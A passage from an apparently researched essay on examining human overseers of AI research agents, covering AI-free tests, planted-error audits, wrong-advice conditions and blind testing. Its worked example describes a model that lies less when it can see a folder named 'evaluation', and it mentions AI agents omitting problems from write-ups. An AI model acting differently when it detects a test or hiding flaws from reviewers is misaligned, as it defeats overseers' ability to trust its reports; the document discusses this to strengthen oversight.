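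The developer has to test trainees without AI, because practice marks don't show whether training with AI has helped or harmed their own ability. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), a randomized study of 153 students learning to write proofs, those with early access to an AI system gained about two and a half points on their homework. On the midterm that followed, taken without AI, they averaged 69.95 and the others 71.52, a difference well within chance. Asking trainees how much they have learned isn't a reliable substitute for a test. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the students in the Turkish trial who used AI were too optimistic about their learning. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, students with AI scored higher on the test but did not rate their own knowledge any higher.

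### Building the examination

The examiner must start with reports that are new to the candidate. An AI tutor can produce unlimited practice reports, and one of them may contain the flaw the examiner has chosen, in different words. Trattner recommends using software to check practice and test items for overlap in wording and meaning, then having people look for paraphrases it missed. To do this for overseers, the examiner would need a full log of what the tutor showed each candidate. The examination needs convincing flawed reports, which take a separate skill to write, and it must also include sound ones so that a candidate can't pass by flagging everything.

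Candidates can also use one exam item to answer another. In one of their pilots, Shen and Tamkin saw participants scroll between quiz questions and guess answers from code in other questions, so they split the quiz into separate pages. The danger is greater with research reports. A candidate who gets both a flawed report and a corrected copy can find the flaw by comparing them, without understanding the research, so the examiner should give the two versions to different people.

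Some time must then pass between the end of training and the test. Trattner suggests 7 to 14 days as an example, with later tests for professional uses, because a good result after a week does not show that the skill will last for months. The examiner must also decide what candidates may do in the meantime. If they keep practicing with the tutor, there is no delay. A developer in a hurry could let them do supervised reviews without AI, but those reviews are also training, so everyone should get the same amount. Barcaui gave a surprise test after 45 days, whereas a candidate who knows the date can cram. The examiner could reduce that advantage by announcing only a range of dates.

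An examination without AI needs a detailed list of permitted resources. An overseer might reasonably have the report, its code and raw data, a programming environment, a statistics textbook and offline copies of the software manuals. The examiner would have to exclude chatbots, code editors that complete lines with a language model, and search engines that display AI-written answers. Personal notes are a harder case because they may contain a tutor's checklist. If the certificate is meant to cover people who work with a checklist, the fairest solution is to give every candidate the same one. The certificate should reproduce the list of permitted resources, since a score earned with the raw data at hand is weak evidence of what the candidate could find in the write-up alone.

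#### Cases at increasing distance

A candidate may catch new examples of the flaws she practiced and nothing else. Trattner deals with this by sorting test items into near, intermediate and far. He writes about fact-checking, but the scheme carries over. Suppose the tutor taught a candidate to ask whether a model could recognize a test from a folder named "evaluation":

- In a near case, another report claims that training removed deception, and this time the clue is a phrase that appears in every test conversation. The subject and the kind of evidence are the same.
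- An intermediate case stays with deception but uses different evidence. The researchers read the model's internal activity with a "lie detector", which they tried only on lies about geography. It may be detecting geography.
- A far case needs the same idea in another field. In a drug trial, patients in the treatment group get a dry mouth, work out that they are taking the real drug, and report feeling better.

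The drug trial tests whether the candidate understands that a subject who knows about a test can spoil it, or has only learned to look at folder names. Alignment research also changes quickly, so next year's reports may differ from today's practice reports about as much as the intermediate cases do. But if a far case requires medical knowledge that overseers don't need, a low score may show only that the candidate lacks it, so the report should explain everything except the flaw.

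The examiner should give a separate result for each distance. A candidate who catches 90 percent of near flaws, 60 percent of intermediate ones and 30 percent of far ones has the same average as one who catches 60 percent at every distance, but the second candidate is probably safer with unfamiliar work. The exam should include several flawed and several sound reports at each distance. If all the far cases were flawed, a candidate could do well on them by distrusting anything strange.

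#### Hidden AI use

People asked to work without AI often use it anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 percent of the no-AI group used it. They made the instructions stricter for a second pilot, and about 25 percent still did. They then switched to a recruiting platform that allowed screen recording, and saw no AI use in the no-AI group or during the quiz.

Cheating of this kind can conceal the effect that an examination is meant to detect. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian et al., 2026), as summarized by Fan, analyzed 3.2 million interactions on a commercial learning platform. After the release of ChatGPT, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. Their later results on such material fell on supervised tests but rose on unsupervised ones, so the unsupervised tests alone would have suggested that students were learning more than before.

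Contractor and Reyes found that students who had AI while learning were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, and they acknowledge that this complicates their result. Weak supervision of a certification exam would therefore tend to raise scores most for candidates who trained with AI and are used to having it, and these are the people whose independence is in doubt.

Candidates should work in a supervised room on the examiner's own computers, with the network off and the screens recorded. This is inconvenient but familiar from other professional examinations. Supervisors can also ask a candidate to explain a few of her verdicts aloud, which would expose someone who had copied them. Software that claims to recognize AI-written text won't replace these measures. Fan considers it too unreliable and unfair to base measurement on, and an overseer's answer may be just one word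 and a line number, which leaves little text to analyze.

### Trattner's two measures

An examination like this produces scores for individuals. Trattner's framework answers a different question, which is what a way of training does to people on average. His first measure, the Epistemic Transfer Effect (ETE), compares how people perform without AI, some time after two kinds of training:

ETE = average delayed score after training *c* − average delayed score after training *k*

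Here *c* is usually training with an AI, and *k* is the comparison condition. Researchers randomly assign people to *c* or *k* and later test everyone on the same kind of new items, after the same delay and with the same resources.

The second measure is Tool-Removal Cost (TRC), which came up earlier, averaged over people who have all finished the same training:

TRC = average score now with the tool − average score now without it

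Again, who has the tool on which item must be randomized. Trattner admits that the name is misleading, because a high TRC doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has lost a skill. TRC will also be high if the course taught people a great deal but the tool is even better.

He uses invented figures to explain how the two fit together. Some days after training, people who practiced with an AI correctly judge 70 percent of new claims. People who practiced without AI also reach 70 percent, and people who did not practice reach 60. Having the AI available adds 20 points for those who trained with it, so TRC is 20. ETE is 0 compared with practice without AI, and 10 compared with no practice.

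People who took the AI course scored ten points higher than the unpracticed group, so they learned something, but they did no better than people who practiced without AI. The comparison with ordinary practice matters if a developer could have trained its overseers without AI. If it has no experts to supervise such practice, the ten-point gain is the relevant figure. Trattner calls the first case "verification on loan", since the AI gives people an extra 20 points while they have it but leaves them no better off later than ordinary practice would.

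A researcher also needs evidence to write "0". If a study finds no significant difference between two courses, they may be equally good, or the study may have been too small to tell. Trattner asks researchers to decide in advance what difference would be negligible, such as five points, and to claim equality only if the whole margin of error lies within that range.

#### The study of 552 adults

To illustrate how much can go wrong, Trattner uses a study in which he and his collaborators had 552 American adults practice on ten health claims. One group saw an AI's verdict at once. Another saw the evidence and had to commit to a judgment before the verdict appeared, and a third practiced with sources and no AI. After a median of eight days, 474 people returned and judged sixteen new claims without AI, using cards that set out the evidence.

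In a short test before the delay, people in the first AI group were right 88.6 percent of the time with the AI and 69.2 percent without it. In the other AI group, the figures were 92.1 and 64.3 percent. The true size of these apparently large Tool-Removal Costs is unclear because everyone had the AI for the first four claims and lost it for the last four. Tiredness may have lowered scores on the later claims, making the costs look too large, or practice may have raised those scores, making the costs look too small.

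The delayed comparison between the AI groups was no clearer. The group that had to commit to a judgment first did slightly worse, but the difference just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.052), and the margin of error was too wide to call the groups equal. The study had no group that skipped the practice, so it couldn't show whether anyone had learned anything. The AI's verdicts were always correct, so the study provides no evidence about how people handle wrong ones. Trattner draws the same conclusions and presents the study as a reason to design a better one.

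#### Why neither measure can certify a person

Both measures are averages over groups. To know how AI training affected one overseer, an examiner would have to compare her with how she would have turned out after different training, which nobody can observe. TRC has a similar problem, because nobody can judge the same report for the first time both with and without the tool. The examiner could use different reports for each, but then chance plays a large part. Suppose a candidate catches 15 of 20 flaws with the tool and 11 of another 20 without it. Even if the tool made no difference to her, a gap of four or more in either direction would occur about a quarter of the time.

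A certificate should depend on the level a candidate reaches on new cases, not on the course's effect on that candidate, even if an examiner could measure that effect. If a veteran researcher's hit rate falls from 85 to 80 percent during an AI course while a newcomer's rises from 20 to 45, the course has harmed the veteran and helped the newcomer, but the veteran is still the one to certify. A developer should therefore use ETE to choose its course and the candidate's own score to decide who passes.

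### Overseers will have AI at work

A reasonable objection is that this examination tests people in conditions they will never meet. Overseers will have AI assistants every day, and nobody certifies accountants by taking away their spreadsheets. Trattner lends the objection some support, observing that a calculator can be valuable without teaching arithmetic, and that independent skill matters most where people are likely to face similar situations without equivalent help. An examiner who withholds AI could reject someone who is mediocre alone but excellent with an assistant, and certify someone who reads well alone but uses an assistant badly.

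The comparison with calculators is weaker than it looks, however. A calculator is almost never wrong about sums, so a user who can't do long division loses nothing by relying on it. The developer employs an overseer because the AI agents doing the research may make mistakes, often ones that the assistant would make too. A mistaken assistant can be worse than none. DeVerna and colleagues, whom Trattner cites, found that imperfect fact-checking by a language model could make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. When the assistant offers nothing useful about a flaw, the overseer has to rely on their own judgment.

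Still, the objection defeats an examination that consists only of unaided work, because people who judge well alone may not judge well with an AI assistant. In one of Vicente and Matute's tissue experiments, people who had judged the problem pictures well alone made about five times as many errors on them once the AI gave wrong advice. They would easily have passed an unaided examination. The examiner also needs to see candidates work with an assistant, particularly one that gives wrong advice.

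### Alone, with sound advice and with wrong advice

Trattner's protocol recommends that, if the ability to detect errors matters, researchers vary whether the advice is correct and report people's responses to correct and incorrect advice separately. For overseers, this suggests an examination in which each candidate reviews some reports alone and others with an assistant's verdict and reasons. The assistant is usually right, but it sometimes calls a flawed report sound or invents a defect in a sound one. Candidates know that the assistant can be wrong, but not which of its verdicts are wrong.

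Here are invented results for two candidates:

| | Candidate A: hit rate / false-alarm rate | Candidate B: hit rate / false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 75% / 10% | 65% / 12% |
| With sound advice | 95% / 4% | 85% / 8% |
| With wrong advice | 25% / 50% | 55% / 18% |

Candidate A is better alone and better with a good assistant, but when the assistant is wrong she usually follows it. Candidate B makes less use of good advice and resists bad advice far better. Which of them will catch more flaws at work depends on how often the assistant there is wrong. If it gives wrong advice on a share *w* of flawed reports, an overseer's overall hit rate is

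(1 − *w*) × hit rate with sound advice + *w* × hit rate with wrong advice

When the assistant is wrong on 10 percent of the flawed reports, A catches 88 percent of the flaws and B catches 82 percent. When it is wrong on 50 percent, A catches 60 percent and B catches 70 percent. A and B catch the same share when it is wrong on about 25 percent.

The examiner therefore has to keep the scores separate. A single average for "performance with AI" would rank A or B first depending on how much wrong advice the examiner happened to include. With separate scores, an employer can use its own estimate of *w* and revise it when the assistant changes. If the overseer's main task is to catch what the assistant misses, the employer should look mostly at the last row, where B finds more than twice as many flaws as A. That row is also the closest the examination comes to measuring error independence.

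The scores for working alone are still needed, partly because they help explain the others. Someone who misses a flaw after wrong advice may have deferred to the assistant, or may never have been able to see the flaw. If she usually catches such flaws alone, deference is the likelier explanation, and she may need practice in disagreeing with an assistant more than another course in statistics. A candidate with nearly the same scores in all three rows is probably ignoring the assistant, which protects him from its mistakes but also means he gets no benefit from it.

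#### Making the advice fair

The order of the parts should vary between candidates to avoid the problem that spoiled Trattner's short test. The examiner should present advice as the overseer will see it on the job, and many overseers will start the working day with the assistant's summary. Having the candidate record a verdict on each report before seeing the advice would be simpler and would give two results per report, but people who have already committed to a verdict may treat advice differently from people who see it first.

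Choosing which wrong advice to show candidates is harder. Advice the examiner writes may be clumsy and easy to reject. An assistant's real mistakes are more convincing, and the examiner can collect them by running the assistant on reports with known flaws. But an assistant tends to fail on difficult reports, so a candidate who does badly on them might have done badly without the advice too. Trattner's remedy is to vary the correctness of advice independently of difficulty. Here, the examiner would give the same difficult reports to other candidates with either no advice or sound advice. The examiner can then estimate how much the wrong advice harms the group's performance, and allow for the difficulty of the reports when scoring each candidate.

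It is hard to choose how much wrong advice to include. If the assistant at work misses one flaw in ten, a realistic examination with 20 flawed reports would contain only two wrong reassurances, far too few to judge anyone by. If the examiner includes ten, candidates may notice that the assistant is unreliable and become warier than they would be at work. Noticing does not fully protect them, since four out of five participants in one of the tissue experiments noticed the AI's mistakes and many still followed it. But a good score on an examination with wrong advice is likely to overstate how well the overseer will resist an assistant that has been right all week.

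Examiners should give wrong advice only on examination cases. Trattner warns against withdrawing help during real high-stakes decisions and recommends simulations or past cases. That warning applies even more strongly to deliberate misinformation. People in the tissue experiments kept making the AI's mistake after its help was withdrawn, so a candidate could still believe something false that the examiner taught her after the examination ends. Trattner's protocol ends with a session in which participants get reliable corrections. For overseers, that session should correct every piece of wrong advice before they review a real report.

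## Audits with planted errors

An examiner who withholds AI from candidates, or gives them wrong advice, still needs research reports with known flaws. The notes that explain why a paper was withdrawn often fail to specify the error, as Xi, Rao and colleagues point out in *FLAWS* (2025), so it is usually easier to add an error to a sound report than to use a withdrawn paper. A planted error is a flaw added to research on purpose to see whether a reviewer finds it. An audit is a batch of reports, some with planted errors and the rest untouched.

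In the 1990s, researchers tested medical journal reviewers by planting errors in manuscripts. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* (2023) proposes using test manuscripts to measure how accurately scientists spot faulty methods. In 2025 and 2026, several groups built collections of papers with planted errors to test AI reviewers. The AI systems' scores don't show how well people find errors, but the groups learned a good deal about how to write test items.

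### From a sound report to a marked answer

The examiner starts with reports believed to be sound. If a report already contains a serious mistake, a candidate may find it and still lose marks for missing the planted one. Xi and colleagues therefore used only papers that had passed peer review at a leading machine-learning conference. They also chose recent papers, which the AI models were less likely to have seen in training.

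Human reviewers can also identify the original paper. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) planted errors in published papers after changing the titles and removing the names. Some reviewers searched the literature and found the originals. They either assumed that the work must be good or guessed that someone had corrupted it and looked harder for errors. Anyone testing an overseer should therefore plant errors in unpublished reports, which a developer with many AI agents has plenty of.

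Next, the examiner plants the errors and records the type, place and severity of each. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) used a design worth adopting. They made four copies of each of 30 papers, left one copy untouched and added four errors to each of the others. One error was in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one of a general kind, such as a mismatch between methods and results. One paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors. Across the three copies, each type appeared once as a subtle error, once as a clear one and once as a blatant one. Putting all twelve errors in a single copy would have made it unlike any normal paper.

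For overseers, one flaw per spoiled report is better still. An overseer gives one verdict on each report, and someone who has found a fatal flaw has little reason to look for a second. Schroter and colleagues, who put fourteen errors in each paper, suspect that some reviewers stopped once they had found enough to reject the paper. If so, those reviewers could have found more errors than they listed.

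Each candidate then receives a mixture of spoiled and untouched reports, but never two versions of the same one. The examiner says that some reports are flawed, but not how many. An even split measures hits and false alarms equally well, although people may search less carefully at work, where flaws are rarer. The candidate accepts or flags each report. If she flags one, she also says where the problem is and explains in a sentence or two why it changes the conclusion.

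The examiner marks these answers against a key written before the test. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, gave an AI reviewer credit only if it identified both where an error was and what was wrong. Human markers can apply this kind of key consistently. In a study by Schroter and colleagues, two people counted the major errors that reviewers had found, without knowing which reviewers had been trained. Their counts agreed at 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two editors' ratings of the general quality of the same reviews agreed at only 0.65.

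### Why some reports must stay untouched

If every report in an audit were flawed, a candidate who flagged them all would get full marks. A course that only made people more suspicious would also raise their scores, and the examiner could not tell this from an improvement in judgment.

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and included no untouched copies. The best AI system found 71 of the errors but made 512 comments, and systems that found more errors generally commented more. Litvak did not check whether the other comments were correct, and warns that the results do not measure false positives. When Xi and colleagues let their best model name ten suspicious passages per paper instead of three, its score rose from 19 to 39 percent. An overseer's examination should ask for one verdict and one main reason, so that an overseer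 cannot pass by listing every conceivable doubt.

With untouched copies, the examiner can estimate how many hits come from real recognition. Suppose that a candidate recognizes the flaw in a share *D* of the flawed reports. In the rest, she sees nothing relevant but still flags some for bad reasons, at the same rate *F* at which she flags sound reports. Her hit rate is then

*H* = *D* + (1 − *D*)*F*

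and solving for *D* gives

*D* = (*H* − *F*) ÷ (1 − *F*)

A candidate who flags 85 percent of the flawed reports and 70 percent of the sound ones recognizes about 50 percent of the flaws. A second candidate, who flags 60 percent of the flawed reports and only 5 percent of the sound ones, recognizes about 58 percent. On a test without sound reports, the first candidate would have looked far better. These estimates assume that baseless suspicion is as common with flawed reports as with sound ones, which may be wrong, so the examiner should also read the candidates' reasons for flagging reports.

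A report without a planted error can still contain a flaw that nobody knew about. Zubeldia and colleagues therefore checked the definite complaints that AI reviewers made about the unaltered copies, and classified each as a confirmed problem, a false positive or ambiguous. An examiner of overseers would have to do the same before recording a false alarm, and experts will sometimes disagree about how to classify a complaint.

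### What journal reviewers catch

Experienced reviewers miss most planted errors. Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper that a weekly medical journal had accepted, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. Of the 221 who replied, the median reviewer commented on two weaknesses and nobody commented on more than five, according to their summary in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (the full paper appeared in 1998). One group did not know it was in a study, and its results did not differ significantly from the others'.

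That year Baxt and colleagues also published a test in which they sent 262 reviewers an invented paper with ten major errors. An examiner who invents the whole paper controls everything in it, but has no sound original to use as the untouched copy. Callaham also used a fictitious manuscript, to test whether journal editors know who their good reviewers are. The editors did to some extent, as reviewers they rated highly reported twice as many flaws as those they rated low. But how often a reviewer recommended acceptance, and how often the reviewer's advice matched the final decision, were poor guides to how well the reviewer found flaws. A developer should therefore be careful about judging its overseers by how much they reject or how often they agree with their managers.

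The fullest results come from the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analyzed reviews by 607 people who were all sent the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29 to 33 percent. In all three papers they were most likely to notice biased randomization, where something other than chance influenced which treatment a participant received, but fewer than 40 percent of the reviewers who did not reject a paper had noticed it.

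These percentages are not the hit rates that matter for an overseer. Among reviewers who completed at least two reviews, 70 percent recommended rejecting the first paper, although they found an average of only 2.67 of its nine major errors. One or two serious errors are enough to justify rejecting a paper, and nine gave reviewers many chances to find one. If each paper had contained a single major error, far more reviewers might have let it through. An overseer reading the report on deception is in that position, because the report's only error is the name of a folder.

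#### What short training changed

Schroter and colleagues also tested whether training helps, which makes their trial relevant to training overseers quickly. After reviewing the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a one-day workshop, another received a self-teaching package, and a third had no training. The reviewers received the second paper two or three months later.

| Average number of major errors found, out of nine | No training | Self-taught | Workshop |
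|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper | 2.13 | 3.14 | 2.96 |
| Third paper, about six months later | 2.71 | 3.37 | 3.18 |

Trained reviewers found about one more error than untrained reviewers on the second paper. On the third, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for first-paper scores and the number of comparisons. The 2004 paper describes the benefit as no longer apparent, but the trained reviewers did not get worse. The untrained reviewers found more errors than before and partly caught up, perhaps because they had practiced on two papers or because the third paper was easier.

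Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. On the second paper, 92 percent of the self-taught group did so, compared with 84 percent of the workshop group and 76 percent of the untrained group. On the third, 91 percent of the self-taught group and 74 percent of the untrained group did, still a significant difference. All three papers deserved rejection, so this was an improvement. But the effect lasted longer than the measurable advantage in finding errors, so training may partly have made people stricter with everything. The trial included no sound papers, so nobody knows how many of those the trained reviewers would have rejected.

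Other evidence on training is no more encouraging. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, found ten studies of training for peer reviewers and concluded that training may slightly improve their ability to detect errors. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect of training on the quality of their reports, though the margin of error was wide and the trials' results were inconsistent. A course of several weeks with a good AI tutor might achieve more than a day with journal editors, but the developer would have to show this. Trainees' enthusiasm would not be evidence of it, since about four-fifths of the people in each of the *BMJ* training groups had expected their reviews to improve.

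#### Good news and missed errors

Reviewers also search less thoroughly when they read about a success. Emerson and colleagues (2010) sent 210 reviewers at two orthopedic journals a report on a medical trial. The report had two versions, which differed only in whether they described a positive finding or no difference between the treatments. According to *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, reviewers detected more errors in the version with no difference. They gave the identical methods section a higher mark in the positive version and were more likely to recommend that version for publication.

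If candidates check disappointing reports more carefully than successful ones, an audit that plants most of its errors in disappointing reports will make them seem more alert than they would be at work, where AI agents mostly report methods that worked. The examiner could write each flawed report in two versions, one announcing a success and one a failure, and give them to different candidates. A large gap in detection rates between the versions would be worth reporting to an employer, since a developer that wants to release a model will also be hoping for good news.

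#### Junior reviewers with a checklist

The most promising result for rapid training comes from a study in which the errors were not planted. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) recruited 119 junior researchers and clinicians who had never reviewed a randomized trial. After an online training module with practice extracts and feedback, each of them checked one real manuscript with a tool called COBPeer. Reviewers use it to record whether a manuscript reports specific points in eight areas, such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments, and to compare the main outcome with the one registered in advance. Chauvin and colleagues compared the answers with the journals' own reviews of the same manuscripts, using correct answers supplied by pairs of experienced specialists.

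| | Juniors with COBPeer: hit rate / false-alarm rate | Journals' usual reviews: hit rate / false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reporting | 86% / 39% | 20% / 23% |
| Switched main outcome | 61% / 23% | 11% / 2% |

The juniors found far more of the gaps but also raised more false alarms. For incomplete reporting, *D* is about 77 percent for the juniors and roughly zero for the journals' usual reviewers. Those reviewers complained about complete passages slightly more often than about incomplete ones, so an editor could not use their complaints to tell which passages were incomplete.

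But the comparison is unfair to the journals' reviewers. They had written ordinary reviews before anyone planned the study, and Chauvin and colleagues counted any item they did not mention as approved. The juniors had to answer a question about every item. Some of the juniors' false alarms may also reflect different rules. The tool classed an area as incomplete if a single point was missing, whereas the specialists did so only if the gap would be a real obstacle to someone reviewing the evidence later.

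Whether a report contains a particular piece of information is a fairly clear-cut question, and the juniors had the checklist in front of them. The study therefore shows that beginners can do this kind of checking with a tool after short preparation, but not that they could find a flaw missing from the list, as an overseer must. The false alarms would also create extra work. If an overseer had the juniors' rates for incomplete reporting and read 100 reports, 20 of them flawed, she would flag about 17 of the flawed reports and 31 of the sound ones, and somebody would have to investigate all 48.

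### How to write errors worth finding

Litvak's first set of planted errors was useless because the AI systems found them too easily. Producing harder ones took several rounds of rewriting, and the most useful change was to delete text as well as alter it. In one paper, Litvak removed the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main measure. In another, he removed the researchers' statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions, so a reader could no longer rule out that they had picked the results they liked. Seven of the 100 errors were missed by every system, and all seven were deletions.

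Nobody has shown that people find deletions harder by the same margin, but it would not be surprising. An altered number can look suspicious, but readers can only notice a missing sentence if they know what should have been there. Deletions also resemble one of the habits Greenblatt reported in AI agents, leaving problems out of their write-ups.

Planted omissions are harder to mark fairly. Removing a sentence about how the researchers measured something does not make the measurement wrong. A candidate who accepts the report may have missed the gap, or may have seen it and assumed it was innocent. The examiner can avoid this ambiguity by choosing a fact that invalidates the conclusion and deleting it from the write-up but leaving it in the accompanying data or code, where a candidate who wonders about the gap can find it.

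Alharbi also took care that every error could be found. He planted 145 errors in 55 papers and left the evidence against each one elsewhere in the same paper. In one paper, he changed a speed-up from 2.25 times to 2.5 times in one place but not in the results. In another, he changed a sentence to say that a quantity increased, while the figure it described showed a decrease. A reviewer can prove each error by comparing the two places, which gives the examiner an answer that nobody can dispute.

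Contradictions like these mostly test whether someone compares passages, and software may soon do that more reliably than people. The flaws an overseer most needs to catch often involve no contradiction. In the report on deception, the text matches the tables and the tables match the data, but the conclusion still doesn't follow. Xi and colleagues planted flaws closer to this kind. They chose a central claim in each paper, had a language model rewrite passages so that the claim no longer held, and filtered out trivial changes. They deliberately excluded lesser weaknesses, such as a missing reference or too few comparisons, because these do not invalidate a claim, and an overseer's audit needs to exclude them for the same reason.

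All four groups used AI models to help write the planted errors. This is sensible for testing AI reviewers at scale, but an examiner of overseers should hesitate to copy it. A model asked to invent flaws will presumably choose ones it already knows about, and if a similar model taught the candidate, her checklist probably covers them. The examiner therefore needs some flaws from other sources. People could write these, or the examiner could collect real mistakes that AI reviewers have missed and recreate them in new reports.

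#### Two kinds of severity

An examiner also has to grade the errors by difficulty, or a candidate could pass by finding only the easy ones. Zubeldia and colleagues use three levels, subtle, clear and blatant, which are a reasonable start. Among numerical errors, a subtle one might be a mismatch in the second decimal between the abstract and the main text, a clear one two swapped digits, and a blatant one percentages that add up to more than 100. They warn that the levels are comparable only within a type of error, so a subtle error in mathematics may be harder or easier to find than a subtle one in a citation.

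Their scale mixes how visible an error is with how much it matters. The subtle errors of their general type include typos that make no difference, but the folder name in the deception report is just as hard to notice and overturns the result. Schroter and colleagues graded errors as major or minor, which is closer to a measure of importance, and found that including the minor errors in the score did not change their results.

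An overseer's audit should treat a flaw's importance and its visibility separately. Importance determines whether something counts as a flaw, and so whether the overseer should flag the report, while visibility determines how difficult the item is. The examiner can estimate visibility and correct the estimate by trying the item on people who will not take the examination. If everyone finds a supposedly subtle flaw, the estimate was too low. If no one finds it, even after a hint, the flaw may be too obscure to be fair, or the examiner may be wrong about it.

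### One item from start to finish

Suppose an examiner wants to turn the report on deception into an audit item. In the original report, the number of lies in 100 test conversations fell from 40 to 2, and the agent concluded that its training method removes deception.

Even a flawless experiment with 100 conversations could not support such a broad claim. A strict candidate could reasonably flag the sound copy for this, so the examiner first narrows the conclusion to "the trained model rarely lies in ordinary conversations of this kind". In the sound copy, the conversations are in a folder called "batch_07", and nothing the model sees distinguishes them from ordinary use.

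To plant the error, the examiner renames the folder from "batch_07" to "evaluation_07". The new name appears at the top of every conversation the model reads, but the write-up doesn't mention it. A candidate can find it in the sample conversations and in the code. The examiner has to change the name in every file, because a leftover "batch_07" would let an attentive candidate detect the tampering without thinking about the experiment.

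The answer key should rest on tests of the models, not on the examiner's opinion that a folder name could matter. For the spoiled copy, the examiner needs a model that responds to the name. Suppose it lies in 2 of 100 conversations when the folder is named "evaluation_07" and in 35 of 100 when it is named "batch_07". The examiner can then prove that the spoiled copy's conclusion is false. The model behind the sound copy must lie in only about 2 of 100 conversations without any such clue. These extra runs cost money, but they help the examiner avoid disputes with candidates who fail the item.

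Both copies also contain a harmless oddity. The conversation files are numbered 1 to 101, but number 57 is missing. A log shows that the agent deleted it as a duplicate before testing either model, leaving 100. If only the spoiled copy had the oddity, candidates could get the verdict right by flagging anything that looked untidy.

Here are four possible answers to the spoiled copy:

| Answer | Mark |
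|---|---|
| Flags it: "The model can see the word 'evaluation', so it may be honest only when it knows this is a test. Repeat the test with a neutral name." | Correct verdict, full credit |
| Flags it: "Conversation 57 is missing, so the results are unreliable." | Correct verdict, no credit |
| Flags it: "The model might behave differently in real use." | Correct verdict, no credit as it stands |
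| Accepts it, but remarks that the folder has an odd name | Miss |

The second answer shows why the reason for rejecting a report matters. If an overseer sent this report back because of conversation 57, the agent would point to the log or restore the file. With her only objection resolved, she would accept the report, and a model that lies in a third of ordinary conversations would be on record as honest. On the sound copy, the same answer is a false alarm. The examiner should therefore publish both the plain hit rate and the share of flawed reports that the candidate flagged for a correct reason.

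The third answer is harder to judge. It is true, and its author may have noticed the folder name and expressed herself badly. But she could write the same sentence about almost any report without opening it. A supervisor can ask her what in this experiment might have revealed to the model that it was being tested. If she points to the folder name, she gets the credit.

A candidate might also find a flaw that the examiner overlooked. For example, the program that decides which answers are lies might mark every refusal as honest, so the trained model could appear more honest just by refusing more often. If she is right, she deserves full credit, and the examiner has to withdraw the "sound" copy because it has the same flaw.

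The examiner can vary the item's difficulty by changing where the clue appears. In a blatant version, every conversation opens with the sentence "This is an evaluation". In a clear version, the folder name is visible in a sample conversation printed in the write-up. In the most difficult version, the folder name appears only in the code, and the examiner has deleted the agent's paragraph describing what the model could see. A candidate who catches only the blatant version knows that a model can behave differently when it recognizes a test, but needs a reminder in the report. A candidate has to ask what the model could see, without being prompted, to catch the most difficult version.

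## Whether catching planted errors predicts catching real flaws

A candidate who flags 16 of the 20 spoiled reports in an audit has a hit rate of 80 percent. Her employer wants to know her hit rate on reports that nobody has tampered with. The employer can assume it is also 80 percent only by assuming that she reviews just as carefully when no one is testing her, that flaws are about as common at work as in the audit, and that real flaws are about as easy to find as planted ones. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the audit score will usually overstate her hit rate on real flaws. The best evidence comes from other kinds of checking, such as crime laboratory analysis, radiology and airport screening.

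### Tests that nobody announces

A candidate in an examination knows that someone will mark every verdict. On the job, with a backlog of reports and a manager pressing her to finish, she may skip the sample conversations. Examiners can check for this by blind insertion, which means putting test items into people's normal work without telling them which items are tests.

Accredited crime laboratories must give their analysts regular proficiency tests, but the analysts usually know when they are being tested because the packaging and paperwork look different. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1977 national study in which laboratories received both declared test samples and samples disguised as routine submissions. Analysts made more false positive and false negative errors on the disguised samples. The gap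 may be different today because instruments have improved.

Hundl and colleagues set up a blind testing program at the Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyzes evidence mainly for the city's police. Staff in a separate quality division invent a case, using a name from a fake-name website and a real street address. They might prepare a blood sample with a known alcohol level or fire a bullet from a gun the police were going to destroy. They package the evidence as the police would and submit it under a consenting officer's name. By 2018 they aimed to make such cases 5 percent of each section's monthly work. From September 2015 to the end of 2018, analysts completed 901 test cases, all satisfactorily, and recognized only 51 as tests.

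Analysts recognized those cases from small details, such as handwriting on some forms that was too neat for a police officer's and fingerprints on a crowbar where nobody using one would hold it. The laboratory gives analysts a Starbucks gift card for spotting a test and charges them a dollar for a wrong guess. It uses the correct guesses to make better fakes, but Hundl and colleagues acknowledge that the reward made analysts hyperaware of the program.

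A record of 901 satisfactory results is less informative about overseers than it seems, because about three-quarters of the cases were blood samples or seized drugs, where the right answer is usually clear-cut. Comparing bullets takes more judgment. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports five and a half years of blind cases in which examiners had to decide whether the same gun had fired two items. The examiners never declared a false match or ruled out a true one. But they called 31 percent of the true matches and 74 percent of the non-matches inconclusive, which the laboratory counts as satisfactory if the markings are too poor to decide. Staff had deliberately made some of the evidence hard to judge, so many of these inconclusive answers were probably right.

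An overseer can also avoid reaching a verdict by sending a report back with a request for more experiments. Whoever marks her blind tests must decide beforehand how to count such requests, or she could get a perfect record by never giving a verdict. The firearms results also describe pairs of people, because a second examiner checks every comparison. That suits a laboratory testing whether its whole system works, but a certificate is about one person.

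The journal reviewers tested by Godlee and colleagues did about as well whether or not they knew they were being tested, but they had little to gain from a good result. A candidate's job may depend on a certification exam, so her performance could drop more after the exam.

#### Blind tests for overseers

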